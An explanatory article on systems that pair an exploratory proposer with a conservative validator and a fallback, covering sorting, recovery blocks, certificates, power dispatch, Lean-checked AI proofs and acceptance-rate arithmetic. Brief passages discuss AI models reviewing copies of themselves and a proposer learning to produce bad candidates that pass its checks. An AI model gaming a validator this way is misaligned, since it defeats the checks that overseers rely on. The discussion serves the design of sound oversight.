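# Exploratory Proposers and Conservative Validators in Automated Decision-Making

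## How the work is divided between proposer, validator and fallback

Some automated decision systems split the work between a component that searches for a decision and a stricter component that decides whether the system may use it. Engineers have built programs this way since the 1960s, in chemistry, flight control and, lately, software agents that run on language models. They do this because methods that find very good decisions are often too complicated to verify, and those simple enough to verify tend to perform poorly. The split lets a designer use a complicated method and still make guarantees about the result, as long as something simpler checks the method's output before the system acts on it.

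The *proposer* searches for candidate decisions. It can be a heuristic, a neural network or a person, and it does not itself guarantee that its candidates are acceptable. The *validator* tests each candidate against a *specification*, the stated conditions that an acceptable decision must meet, and accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. If the validator accepts no candidate, the system uses the *fallback*, which may be to run a simple trusted method, take no action, or refer the case to a person.

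When a request arrives, the system saves its current state. The proposer then computes a candidate in isolation, so that its work has no outside effect yet, and the validator tests the candidate. If the candidate passes, it takes effect. If it fails, or if the proposer crashes or exceeds a time limit, the system discards the candidate, restores the saved state, and either requests another candidate or goes to the fallback. Designs differ in how many further attempts they allow, but they all need a limit, because otherwise a bad proposer could delay the decision forever.

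### Sha's sorting example

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the small example of a program that sorts a list. Correct order is critical, while speed is merely desirable. Suppose engineers can formally verify a bubble sort (prove mathematically that it always sorts correctly), but not a faster and more intricate program, which Sha calls ComplexFastSort. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items that are out of order until none are left, and it is slow on long lists.

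Sha proposes running the two programs in separate virtual machines, with a small verified wrapper around the fast one. The wrapper lets the fast sort rearrange the items in the list but not change, add or delete any. When the fast sort finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to check that each item is in order relative to the next. The designer also sets a timer based on the fast sort's expected speed. If the fast sort finishes in time and its output passes the check, the system uses that output. Otherwise, bubble sort sorts the list.

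Lecture notes on fault tolerance from the University of Mosul (2025) give an example in which the list (8, 7, 13, −4, 17, 44) goes to a fast sort with a hidden bug affecting negative numbers. Suppose the bug leaves −4 at the end, so that the fast sort returns (7, 8, 13, 17, 44, −4). The check makes five comparisons and fails on the last, 44 against −4. Bubble sort then takes over and returns (−4, 7, 8, 13, 17, 44). Now suppose a different bug makes the program ignore minus signs when it compares numbers. It would treat −4 as 4, which is still the smallest number here, and would return the right list by luck. The wrapper would correctly accept that list, because this kind of validator checks only the output, not the program that produced it.

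For 1,000 items, a fast sort needs roughly 10,000 comparisons, the check needs 999, and bubble sort can need 499,500. The check therefore adds about a tenth to the fast sort's comparisons. In the worst case, the fast sort runs and fails and bubble sort starts over, which takes about 2 percent more comparisons than bubble sort alone. On these rough figures, even an unreliable proposer can be worth using, because the arrangement needs fewer comparisons on average than bubble sort alone until the fast sort fails about 98 times in 100.

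The result is guaranteed to be correct whatever is used as the fast sort, even, as Sha points out, a person sorting by hand. The total time never exceeds the timer's limit plus the time for the check and one bubble sort, and engineers can lower this maximum by replacing bubble sort with a faster verified program.

Sha makes the guarantee conditional on protection, timeliness and fault tolerance. Protection means that the unverified program cannot corrupt the wrapper or the bubble sort; a fast sort able to write into the checker's memory could make any list pass. Timeliness means that the trusted parts can run when they need to, which fails if a runaway fast sort occupies the processor and the timer never fires. Fault tolerance here means that the bubble sort works under every fault the designers have allowed for. This condition matters a lot because nothing in this design checks the bubble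 sort's output. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) adds two limits that apply to any system of this type. It protects only the properties it can monitor, and only against faults its developers thought of, a limit she attributes to "developer paranoia".

Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describe a neater version that Sha had used earlier. The program runs quick sort, then always passes the output through bubble sort. If the list is already in order, a sensibly written bubble sort makes one pass, finds nothing to swap and stops, so it serves as both validator and fallback. But if an item were missing from the list, bubble sort alone would sort the rest and return them, an error that the reorder-only wrapper prevents.

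### Two ways for a validator to be wrong

The specification for sorting has two clauses: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the items of the input. A validator is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every candidate that meets it. A bad candidate that gets through is a *false acceptance*, and a good one that the validator turns away is a *false rejection*. Sha's wrapper is both sound and complete for this specification, because the order check is exact and the fast sort has no means of breaking the other clause. (The timer complicates this slightly. A correct list that arrives late counts as a false rejection only if the specification contains no deadline.)

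Most validators fall short of this, sometimes because a full check would take too much computation. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, gives a sorting program whose test requires that the output be in order and add up to the same total as the input. Comparing totals takes less computation than checking that the items are the same, but it is unsound. A faulty sort that receives (1, 2, 3) and returns (2, 2, 2) passes, since both add up to 6. The test can also reject a correct sort of decimal fractions, because computers round as they add and the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6 while 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, so a program that correctly sorts (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) would fail.

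As Melliar-Smith observes, a false acceptance is harder to find than a false rejection because only the rejection appears in the log of failed tests. False acceptances are also the errors that do the damage. For both reasons, designers tend to favor a *conservative* validator, which rejects when in doubt and so produces more false rejections but fewer false acceptances.

Taken to its limit, that preference leads to a validator that rejects everything, which is perfectly sound but useless. In the sorting program, the output would still always be correct, because bubble sort would produce every list, but the fast sort would only add delay. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, illustrates this with an exercise about grades. A student called Joe must write a sorting routine, which earns an A if it is correct and fast, a B if it is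 correct but slow, and an F if it is incorrect. Joe can write bubble sort but has only a 50 percent chance of getting quick sort right. If he hands in quick sort alone, he is equally likely to get an A or an F, while bubble sort alone earns a certain B. If he hands in quick sort with a sound and complete check and bubble sort as the fallback, he gets an A or a B. If the validator rejects everything, he always gets a B, as he would with bubble sort alone, but has to do more work.

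Joe's last two programs score the same on any measure of safety, because neither ever fails. To judge such a design, we also need to know how often good candidates get through and how much better they are than what the fallback would have done. If they are no better, even a perfect validator adds nothing.

### Where the design comes from

Programs that generate candidates and then test them are about as old as artificial intelligence. A well-known early example is DENDRAL, which its makers, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), describe in their retrospective *DENDRAL* as the first expert system for forming scientific hypotheses. It proposed structures for an unknown molecule and tested them against measurements from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. DENDRAL had a proposer and a form of validator, but little fallback. It produced hypotheses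 for a chemist to consider, so an empty list was disappointing but didn't create an emergency.

The fallback came from work on fault-tolerant software, where a program has to carry on after a failure. In the 1970s Brian Randell and others developed the *recovery block*, a section of a program with an acceptance test, a primary routine and one or more alternates. The primary runs first. If its result fails the test, the system restores every changed variable to its earlier value and runs the next alternate. If the last alternate fails too, the whole block fails, and any larger block around it starts its own recovery. Unlike Sha's bubble sort, an alternate has to pass the same test as the primary.

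Melliar-Smith's report describes a proposal, which he credits to NASA staff, that is very close to the modern design. Engineers would first build a simple flight-control program and its acceptance test, and validate both at great expense. Later versions with a smoother ride or better fuel economy would enter service only as the primary routine. The old test would stay in place permanently to check them, and the old program would remain available to take over if they failed. By the report's calculation, if a routine errs with probability *f* and the test misses an error with probability *g*, the chance of an undetected error is roughly *f* × *g*, provided the misses are independent of the errors. One error in 1,000 runs and one miss in 100 would give one undetected error in 100,000 runs. Once there are at least two alternates, adding more hardly changes this figure, but improving the test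 lowers it.

Shrivastava and Akinpelu note in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that if the primary shares a test with a fallback that offers only a degraded service, the test can be no stronger than the weakest alternative can pass. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, the task is to add an item to a sequence, and the test checks only that the sequence is consistent afterwards. The alternates get steadily worse, and the last one gives up and leaves an empty sequence, with a warning. Because an empty sequence passes the test, a faulty primary that silently wiped all the data would pass too. Shrivastava and Akinpelu propose adding a stronger condition that applies only to the primary. In general, the standard for a proposer can be higher than the standard for the fallback, and often it should be.

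Sha's 2001 article turned these ideas into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity". A small trusted core secures the critical requirements, and the complicated component can be used for everything else. Sha and others have applied the principle mainly to control systems, where the validator often cannot determine whether a command is correct, so it checks instead whether the simple controller could still recover from the command's effects.

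### Neighbouring designs

Several other arrangements also use more than one component to improve a decision, and it is easy to confuse them with this one.

Majority voting is the most similar method. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system adopts the answer that most versions give. The vote never tests an answer against the specification, so three sorting programs that share a bug with negative numbers will agree on the same wrong list. Voting also divides the development effort among several versions. Sha's article, in Foo's summary, models the reliability of a program as *e*^(−*Ct*/*E*), which falls with complexity *C* and running time *t* and rises with development effort *E*. With *C* and *t* set to 1 and a total effort of 10, a single version that gets all the effort has a reliability of 0.905. Three versions with a third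 of the effort each have *R* = 0.741, and a two-out-of-three vote among them works with probability *R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*), or 0.833, which is lower than for the single version. The same three programs in a recovery block with a perfect test fail only if all three fail, so the reliability is 1 − (1 − *R*)³, or 0.983. The difference shows how much more a good test can add than a vote, though the comparison favors the recovery block because the model assigns no effort to the perfect test, and Sha concedes that perfect tests and independent faults are both hard to achieve.

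Ranking means producing several candidates, scoring them and using the best. A ranker returns a candidate even when all of them are wrong. Given five wrongly sorted lists, it returns the one with the fewest items out of place, and the program continues with a wrong list. Ranking is useful inside a proposer for choosing what to submit. It becomes validation only when candidates must reach a minimum score and there is a plan for when none does.

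A designer can also build the constraints into the solver, so that it searches only among permissible answers. Sha's wrapper does this for half of the specification by preventing the fast sort from losing an item, so nobody needs to check for lost items. Where possible, this is better than checking afterwards, because the solver spends no effort on candidates that will fail. But the designer then has to trust whatever enforces the constraint. A wrapper that permits only reordering is small enough to verify. If the constraint is enforced somewhere inside a large optimisation program, the guarantee depends on that program being correct, which is the dependence a separate validator was meant to avoid.

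Pairs of fast and slow solvers resemble the design most closely in outline. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, presents SOFAI, in which a fast solver suggests an action based on past experience and a third module decides whether to use it or call a slower solver that reasons step by step. The decision depends on the fast solver's confidence and track record, the expected gain from the slow solver, and the time remaining. If there is too little time for the slow solver, SOFAI uses the action from the fast, untrusted solver, whereas Sha's sorting program switches to its trusted method when time runs out.

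That makes sense because SOFAI is meant to use computing time well. In the experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which some cells and moves carried penalties. With one version of the fast solver, SOFAI earned better average rewards than the slow solver alone in less than a third of the time. But it does not enforce the constraints. It violated an average of 1.75 per trip at the lowest setting for risk aversion and 0.94 at the highest. Some violations were bad luck, since each move had a 10 percent chance of going astray. Others were possible because, even at the highest setting, the module compares expected rewards with costs and never checks a move against a list of constraints.

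### When the reviewer is a copy of the proposer

A system in which one copy of a language model proposes an action and a second copy reviews it is harder to classify. If the second copy's rejection blocks the action and triggers a fallback, that copy acts as the validator and the system has all three parts. If the second copy only picks the better of two drafts, it is a ranker. If it rewrites the draft and sends out the new version without further review, it is part of the proposer, and nothing has validated the result.

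Having a proposer, a validator and a fallback does not by itself supply the guarantee. Melliar-Smith names independence between the routines and the acceptance test as an assumption of the whole method, and the one most likely to be unjustified. In the sorting program, using a second copy as the validator would be like running the buggy fast sort again and comparing the two outputs. They would match every time, so the check would never catch the bug. A reviewing model can do better if it gets a different and easier task, such as checking a proposed payment against a written list of conditions without having to work out what the payment should be. The two copies still share their training, though, so they probably share some mistakes. It seems fairest to call the second copy a validator of unknown soundness. Unlike with a check that compares neighbouring numbers, nobody can prove what it will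 reject, so the case for relying on it has to come from measuring how often it lets bad candidates through.

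## Certificates: when checking is easier than finding

For some decisions, the proposer can supply, along with its answer, evidence that makes the answer easy to check, which computer scientists call a *certificate*. The validator tests the certificate instead of repeating the search, so it can be small and fast even when the proposer is large and slow.

Melliar-Smith's test for the sorting program compared totals, so it accepted a faulty sort that turned (1, 2, 3) into (2, 2, 2). Suppose the sort must also output each item's position in the original list. The checker confirms that every item matches the one at its listed position and that no position appears twice. Now (2, 2, 2) fails, because the original list had only one 2 and its position can be used only once. The check takes one pass through the list and needs no wrapper to restrict what the sort can do. However, a careless proposer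 can have a correctly sorted list rejected by supplying the wrong positions.

### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer together with a certificate that the answer is correct. McConnell, Mehlhorn and two co-authors surveyed these algorithms in 2011. Checking the certificate has to be simpler in some sense than running the algorithm. Otherwise every program would qualify, because running it a second time would count as a check. A certifying algorithm counts as efficient if it and its checker together take at most a constant factor longer than the fastest known algorithm that gives no certificate.

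Suppose a manager wants to divide the staff into two shifts so that no two people who quarrel work together. If a valid rota exists, it serves as the certificate, and the checker confirms that each quarrelling pair is on different shifts. If none exists, the certificate is a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people in it, such as Ana with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ana. Ben and Cara must both take the shift Ana doesn't, but they quarrel with each other. The manager can check this ring, but would have to trust an ordinary program that only answered "impossible". A theorem of graph theory guarantees that either a valid rota or an odd ring always exists, so a correct program can always supply one of them.

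A certificate can rule out alternatives that nobody has checked. Suppose a program returns 18 as the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. Two divisions confirm that 18 divides both, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The extended Euclidean algorithm returns 18 along with the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

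The user of a certifying algorithm has to trust the checker, the theorem that links a valid certificate to a correct answer, and the hardware, but not the algorithm itself. If a bug in the algorithm produces a wrong answer, that answer gets through only if the checker also has a bug that hides it, and checkers are often short enough for engineers to verify formally.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to programs from untrusted sources. Suppose a stranger has written a fast routine that a user wants to run inside an operating system, where a bad memory access could crash the machine. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that the routine may read and write only certain areas of memory. The stranger sends the machine code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. On the user's side, one trusted program derives from the code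 a logical formula that is true only if the code is safe, and another checks that the proof proves that formula. If the check passes, the code can run at full speed with no further monitoring.

An attacker cannot get unsafe code accepted by tampering with the package. The user derives the formula from the code that arrived, so after any change, either the proof no longer fits or the code is still safe.

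The user must trust the proof checker, the formula generator, the logical rules and the machine, but not the author, the compiler or the program that found the proof. The formula generator is the most worrying because it must model the effect of every machine instruction correctly. Andrew Appel later proposed a "foundational" version that removes the generator from the trusted code by proving safety directly from a definition of the machine. Both versions guarantee only that the code follows the policy, so a routine that stays within its memory can still compute the wrong answer.

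### A power-dispatch example

Many decisions have no single right answer, and the user only needs one close to the best. A certificate can help here too. Suppose a grid operator must supply 100 megawatts (MW) from two plants. Plant A can produce up to 60 MW at a cost of 20 per MW, and plant B up to 80 MW at 30 per MW. The proposer offers 55 MW from A and 45 MW from B, which costs 55 × 20 + 45 × 30 = 2,450. The operator will accept any plan that costs at most 3 percent more than the cheapest one.

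The validator could solve the problem itself, but that would defeat the purpose. Instead, the proposer supplies one more number, a price per MW, and the validator uses it to work out a cost that no valid plan can beat. Let *a* and *b* be the outputs of the two plants. With a price of 30, and using the fact that *a* + *b* = 100, the cost of any valid plan is

20*a* + 30*b* = 30 × 100 − 10*a*.

Since *a* cannot exceed 60, the cost is at least 3,000 − 600 = 2,400. Mathematicians call this a *dual bound*. The proposed plan costs 50 more than the bound, a gap of 2.1 percent, so the validator accepts it. (In this case the bound is exact, because 60 MW from A and 40 from B costs 2,400.)

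Now suppose the proposer offers the same plan with a price of 29. The cost of any valid plan becomes

20*a* + 30*b* = 29 × 100 − 9*a* + *b*,

which is at least 2,900 − 540 + 0 = 2,360. The gap now appears to be 90 out of 2,360, or 3.8 percent, and the validator rejects the plan. The plan is as good as it was before, but the evidence for it is weaker. Every price gives a true lower bound, so a bad price can cause a false rejection but never a false acceptance. At a 3 percent tolerance, this plan gets through with any price between about 29.47 and 30.53.

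The validator also has to check that the plan is valid. Running A at 70 MW and B at 30 MW would cost only 2,300, less than the best valid plan, but it would put A over its limit.

### A learned solver for economic dispatch

Grid operators call this problem *economic dispatch*, and real versions have thousands of loads and power lines. A risk study can require solving hundreds of thousands of similar cases. Neural networks can predict a plan for each case much faster than a conventional solver, and on average their plans cost less than 1 percent more than the optimum. In the worst cases, though, researchers have found gaps of more than 100 percent. Proving a limit on a network's error over all possible inputs takes a lot of computation, and a single terrible input would make a mostly good network look unusable.

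Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, check each answer instead. They train one network to predict the plants' outputs and another to predict the prices behind the lower bound. Fixed formulas then adjust the outputs to meet demand within every plant's limits, and complete the prices so that the bound is valid. The program calculates the gap as a percentage of the lower bound, as in the example above. It returns the predicted plan if the gap is within the user's tolerance; otherwise, a conventional solver computes the optimum.

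The procedure measures the gap but doesn't recheck the plant limits or the balance of supply and demand, so its guarantee also depends on the adjustment formulas being right. Rechecking those constraints would add little work. The model also allows a plan to overload a power line at a very high penalty, so a certificate of low cost doesn't by itself guarantee that the plan overloads no lines.

Klamkin and colleagues tested the solver on three models of the European transmission grid, with 240,000 new cases for each. The table gives the average speed-up over the conventional solver at three tolerances. The networks were trained for a 1 percent tolerance.

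| Nodes in the grid | Gap of at most 0.5% | Gap of at most 1% | Gap of at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 1.9 times | 1,783 times | 2,164 times |
| 2,869 | 50 times | 388 times | 1,799 times |
| 9,241 | 64 times | 925 times | 1,113 times |

On the largest grid, the conventional solver took 711 seconds for the whole batch and the networks took 0.64. The ratio of those times is almost exactly the speed-up at 2 percent, which implies that hardly any cases went to the fallback. At 0.5 percent, the same arithmetic implies that the conventional solver still did about 1.5 percent of its original work on the largest grid and more than half on the smallest. Much of the drop in speed-up is explained by the training method, which did not reward the networks for shrinking gaps already below 1 percent. Networks trained to shrink every gap were 168 times faster than the conventional solver on the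 smallest grid at 0.5 percent, but only 589 times faster at 1 percent.

These figures leave out training, which took between 28 and 70 minutes. On the largest grid, training took about six times as long as solving the whole batch conventionally, so the networks start to save time at around the sixth batch. The networks also ran on a powerful graphics processor, while the conventional solver's times assume 24 ordinary processors. Training time and hardware affect the speed-up but not the guarantee on cost.

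### Proof assistants as validators

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules. The formal proof is the certificate, and the check doesn't depend on who wrote it or how many failed attempts came first.

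The user still has to confirm that the author hasn't added unjustified axioms or left gaps. Lean lets people work on unfinished proofs by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Lean can also list all the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes these gaps.

Language models have made this kind of checking much more important because they can write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the ten results the company released in August 2026 and then wrote a Lean proof of each.

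OpenAI's October release was much larger, and the company had checked a smaller share of it. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and a day later it withdrew three manuscripts. As Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains, a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

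Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told reporters that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Release would then have depended on passing the validator. OpenAI instead published the checked and unchecked results together, leaving readers to work out which were which. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof.

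The work of producing certificates may be part of the reason. For a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. So even when a certificate is easy to check, the proposer may have to do a lot of extra work to write it.

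### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but it cannot confirm that this statement means the same thing as the theorem in English. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, the formal statement requires only two whole numbers with the right sum. The kernel will accept a one-line proof of that statement, because the proof is valid. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that uses subtraction can look right while meaning something else.

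The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute of this type. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) puts its Lean certificate at about 230,000 lines and notes that critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a different mismatch, between the Lean proof and the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably represented a solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem can still stand, but the Lean certificate does not cover the proof in the paper.

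An expert therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which no kernel can do. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### Problems with no short certificate

Checking was easy in the dispatch example because the problem was simple. Suppose plant B must now produce either nothing or at least 50 MW. Plant A cannot meet demand alone, so the cheapest plan is now 50 MW from each, at a cost of 2,500. But the best lower bound that any single price can give is still 2,400. The gap is 4.2 percent, so a validator with a 3 percent tolerance would reject the cheapest possible plan.

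A longer certificate fixes this by covering "B off" and "B on" separately. With B off, the plants cannot meet demand. With B on, a price of 20 gives a lower bound of 20 × 100 + 10 × 50 = 2,500, which matches the plan. But each extra plant of this type can double the number of cases, and thirty could produce more than a billion. Good solvers rule out most cases in groups, but no known method guarantees that the remaining certificate will always be short.

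In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Whether a van can visit a list of addresses in under 100 km is such a question, and the certificate is the route. Most researchers believe that answers to some of these questions are inherently harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. If no route under 100 km exists, no known method can always provide a short certificate of that fact, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Ordinary economic dispatch is unusually convenient because it has short certificates in both directions. A plan shows that a given cost is achievable, and prices can show that no cheaper plan exists.

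Proofs in ordinary English have a similar asymmetry. Liu calls verification "the expensive step" now that AI can generate papers so quickly, and describes OSVerify, a tool from his own group. One AI agent suggests possible errors and another judges whether each is real, a design that relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. A confirmed error is a certificate for rejection, because a reader can go straight to the faulty step, but finding no errors doesn't certify that a proof is correct. Twelve rounds of review by other AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof Liu had co-written, and OSVerify then found an error affecting three places. The tool also found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

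### What designers check instead

Certifying that an action will have no harmful side effects is harder still. Suppose a program proposes to delete 4,000 old files from a company's server. One counterexample, such as a payroll script that reads one of the files every December, is enough to refute the claim that this is harmless. To confirm the claim, a validator would need to know about every program and person that might ever use the files, and have a definition of harm precise enough to test. There is no known short certificate for such an open-ended claim.

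Designers usually replace the broad claim that an action is harmless with narrower claims that they can check. Before a program deletes files, for example, the validator might require that every file be in a temporary folder, be more than a year old and not be open in any running program. The operating system can also deny the deletion program access to everything else, which limits the possible damage even if nobody predicted it. Proof-carrying code takes the same approach when its policy restricts memory access rather than requiring proof that a program is harmless in general. For a small enough system, engineers can build a model and have a computer examine every state that the model can reach. If none of those states contains a listed harm, this proves that the listed harms can't occur in the model, but it doesn't cover effects that the model leaves out.

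The designer can also have the program try the deletion on a copy of the server and watch for failures. The test has an unknown chance of missing a problem, and it would miss the payroll script unless somebody thought to run December's jobs.

Another option is to make the action reversible. The program moves the files to a holding area for 90 days, and the validator checks that every file has arrived intact before the program deletes the originals. This is easy to verify and guards against most mistakes that people notice quickly. But if the program runs in March, the files are permanently deleted in June, and the payroll script that needs them in December still fails.

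## Error rates, acceptance thresholds and repeated sampling

Most validators have no certificate to check. Programmers run new code against a few dozen test cases, a bank scores each payment and blocks those that look too much like fraud, and developers ask one language model to judge another's answers. These validators sometimes accept bad candidates and reject good ones, and nobody can prove in advance which decisions will be wrong. A designer can measure how often each mistake happens and use the rates to decide how far to trust an accepted candidate, how strict to make the validator, and whether more searching or more checking would help.

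### The precision of acceptance

Before validation, a candidate has probability *p* of being good. The *true-acceptance rate*, *t*, is the share of good candidates that the validator accepts, and the *false-acceptance rate*, *f*, is the share of bad candidates that it accepts.

Suppose *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 are good, and the validator accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 35 of the 700 bad ones. So it accepts 305 candidates, of which 270, or 88.5 percent, are good. This share is the *precision of acceptance*, and in general

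precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A false-acceptance rate of 5 percent means that the validator accepts 5 percent of bad candidates. The share of accepted candidates that are bad is higher, at 11.5 percent here, and it rises quickly as good candidates become rarer. If only 1 candidate in 100 is good, the same validator accepts 9 good candidates and about 50 bad ones in every 1,000, so its precision is only 15 percent. Its error rates haven't changed, but far more of the candidates it checks are bad. Anyone who introduces a new proposer, or gives the existing one harder cases, therefore has to measure precision again.

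Many validators produce a score, and the designer can make them stricter by raising the score a candidate needs to pass. Suppose a higher cut-off lowers *t* to 0.6 and *f* to 0.005.

| Per 1,000 candidates, 300 of them good | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates accepted | 270 | 180 |
| Bad candidates accepted | 35 | 3.5 |
| Share of all candidates accepted | 30.5% | 18.4% |
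| Precision of acceptance | 88.5% | 98.1% |

The strict setting removes nine in ten false acceptances, but it also rejects a third of the good candidates that the lenient setting accepts.

### How strict to be

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. Let *B* be the benefit of using a good candidate and *C* the cost of using a bad one, and suppose for now that rejecting a candidate gains and costs nothing. If a candidate has probability *q* of being good, accepting it is worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average. This is positive only if

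*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If accepting a bad candidate loses as much as accepting a good one gains, the system should accept any candidate that is more likely good than bad. If the loss is four times the gain, the candidate needs to be at least 80 percent likely to be good, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, at least 99 percent.

If accepting a bad candidate loses four times what accepting a good one gains, the strict setting does better than the lenient one. Taking *B* as 1, the strict setting gains 180 − 4 × 3.5 = 166 per 1,000 candidates, and the lenient one gains 270 − 4 × 35 = 130. The lenient setting's precision of 88.5 percent is above the required 80 percent, but the rule applies to each candidate separately, not to the average. If both settings use the same score, the lenient one accepts everything the strict one does, plus another 121.5 candidates, of which 90 are good and 31.5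 are bad. The system should have rejected these extra candidates, because only 74 percent of them are good.

With the same numbers, moving to the strict setting gives up 90 benefits to avoid 31.5 errors, so it is worthwhile when an error does more than 90/31.5, or about 2.9, times as much harm as a benefit does good.

### What happens to the rejected cases

In practice a rejected case goes to the fallback. If the fallback is worth *V* on average, the expected value of accepting a candidate has to exceed *V* instead of zero, and the threshold becomes (*C* + *V*)/(*B* + *C*). Suppose the fallback is a simple trusted method that yields a fifth of the benefit on each case. The strict setting sends it 121.5 more cases per 1,000, which recovers some of the loss, and the break-even point falls from 2.9 to 2.1. If each rejection instead loses the equivalent of a fifth of the benefit, perhaps because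 a customer has to wait, the break-even point rises to 3.6. A good fallback therefore justifies a stricter validator.

The calculation changes if a person reviews every rejected case and always judges it correctly. Neither setting then loses any good candidates, so *B* no longer matters. The strict setting avoids 31.5 errors but requires 121.5 extra reviews, so it is worth using whenever avoiding one error is worth more than about 3.9 reviews.

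Few organizations can review everything, though, and the strict setting rejects more than 800 cases in every 1,000. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 rejects and the system drops the rest. If they choose at random, they find about 15 good candidates under the strict setting and 4 under the lenient one, and the break-even point falls only to 2.5. They do much better by starting with the highest-scoring rejects. Under the strict setting, these come from the 121.5 borderline cases, of which 74 percent are good, so 100 reviews recover about 74 good candidates. Even if reviewers under the lenient setting found every good candidate it had rejected, the strict setting would be better once the harm from an error reached 1.5 times the benefit of accepting a good candidate.

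### Trying again until something passes

Instead of going straight to the fallback, the system can ask the proposer for another candidate. Suppose the tries are independent, the system uses the first candidate that passes, and it gives up after *N* tries. On each try, the chance that a good candidate appears and passes is *a* = *tp*, and the chance that any candidate passes is *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). For the system to use a good candidate from try *k*, the validator must reject the first *k* − 1 candidates and the next one must be good and pass, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *a*. Adding this up over all *N* tries gives

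chance of success = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the precision of acceptance, and more tries do not improve it. The second factor is the chance that something passes within *N* tries, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. So the chance of success cannot exceed *a*/*s*.

With *p* = 0.3, the lenient setting succeeds 27 percent of the time with one try, 74 percent with five and 86 percent with ten, but it can't exceed 88.5 percent however many tries it gets. The strict setting succeeds only 18 percent of the time with one try and 62 percent with five, but it overtakes the lenient setting at the eleventh try and can reach 98.1 percent. When it is easy to try again, a false rejection only leads to another try, while a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. With enough retries, a strict validator is therefore the better choice even if a wrong answer is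 no worse than no answer.

The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. At *p* = 0.01 it is 15 percent for the lenient setting and 55 percent for the strict one, which needs about 91 tries on average before it accepts anything. People most want a long search to help on hard problems, but nearly every extra candidate there is bad, and each gives the validator another chance to accept a bad one. A sound validator has no such ceiling, because its *f* is zero and *a*/*s* is therefore 1 however rare good candidates are. A mathematician who checks proofs with Lean can let a model fail thousands of times without making the eventual proof less reliable.

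The formula also assumes that the proposer does not learn from the verdicts. If it does, it may get better at producing bad candidates that pass, which would raise *f* as the search goes on.

### Evidence from programming tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this ceiling matters. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks, each with a few tests. Other researchers had later written far more thorough tests for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used the original tests as the validator and the thorough ones to determine which programs were correct, so they could count the wrong programs that passed the validator. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

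One task was to sort a list of number words. Code Llama 7B, a small model, wrote a program that passed the original tests even though it dropped repeated words, returning "one three" for "three one three".

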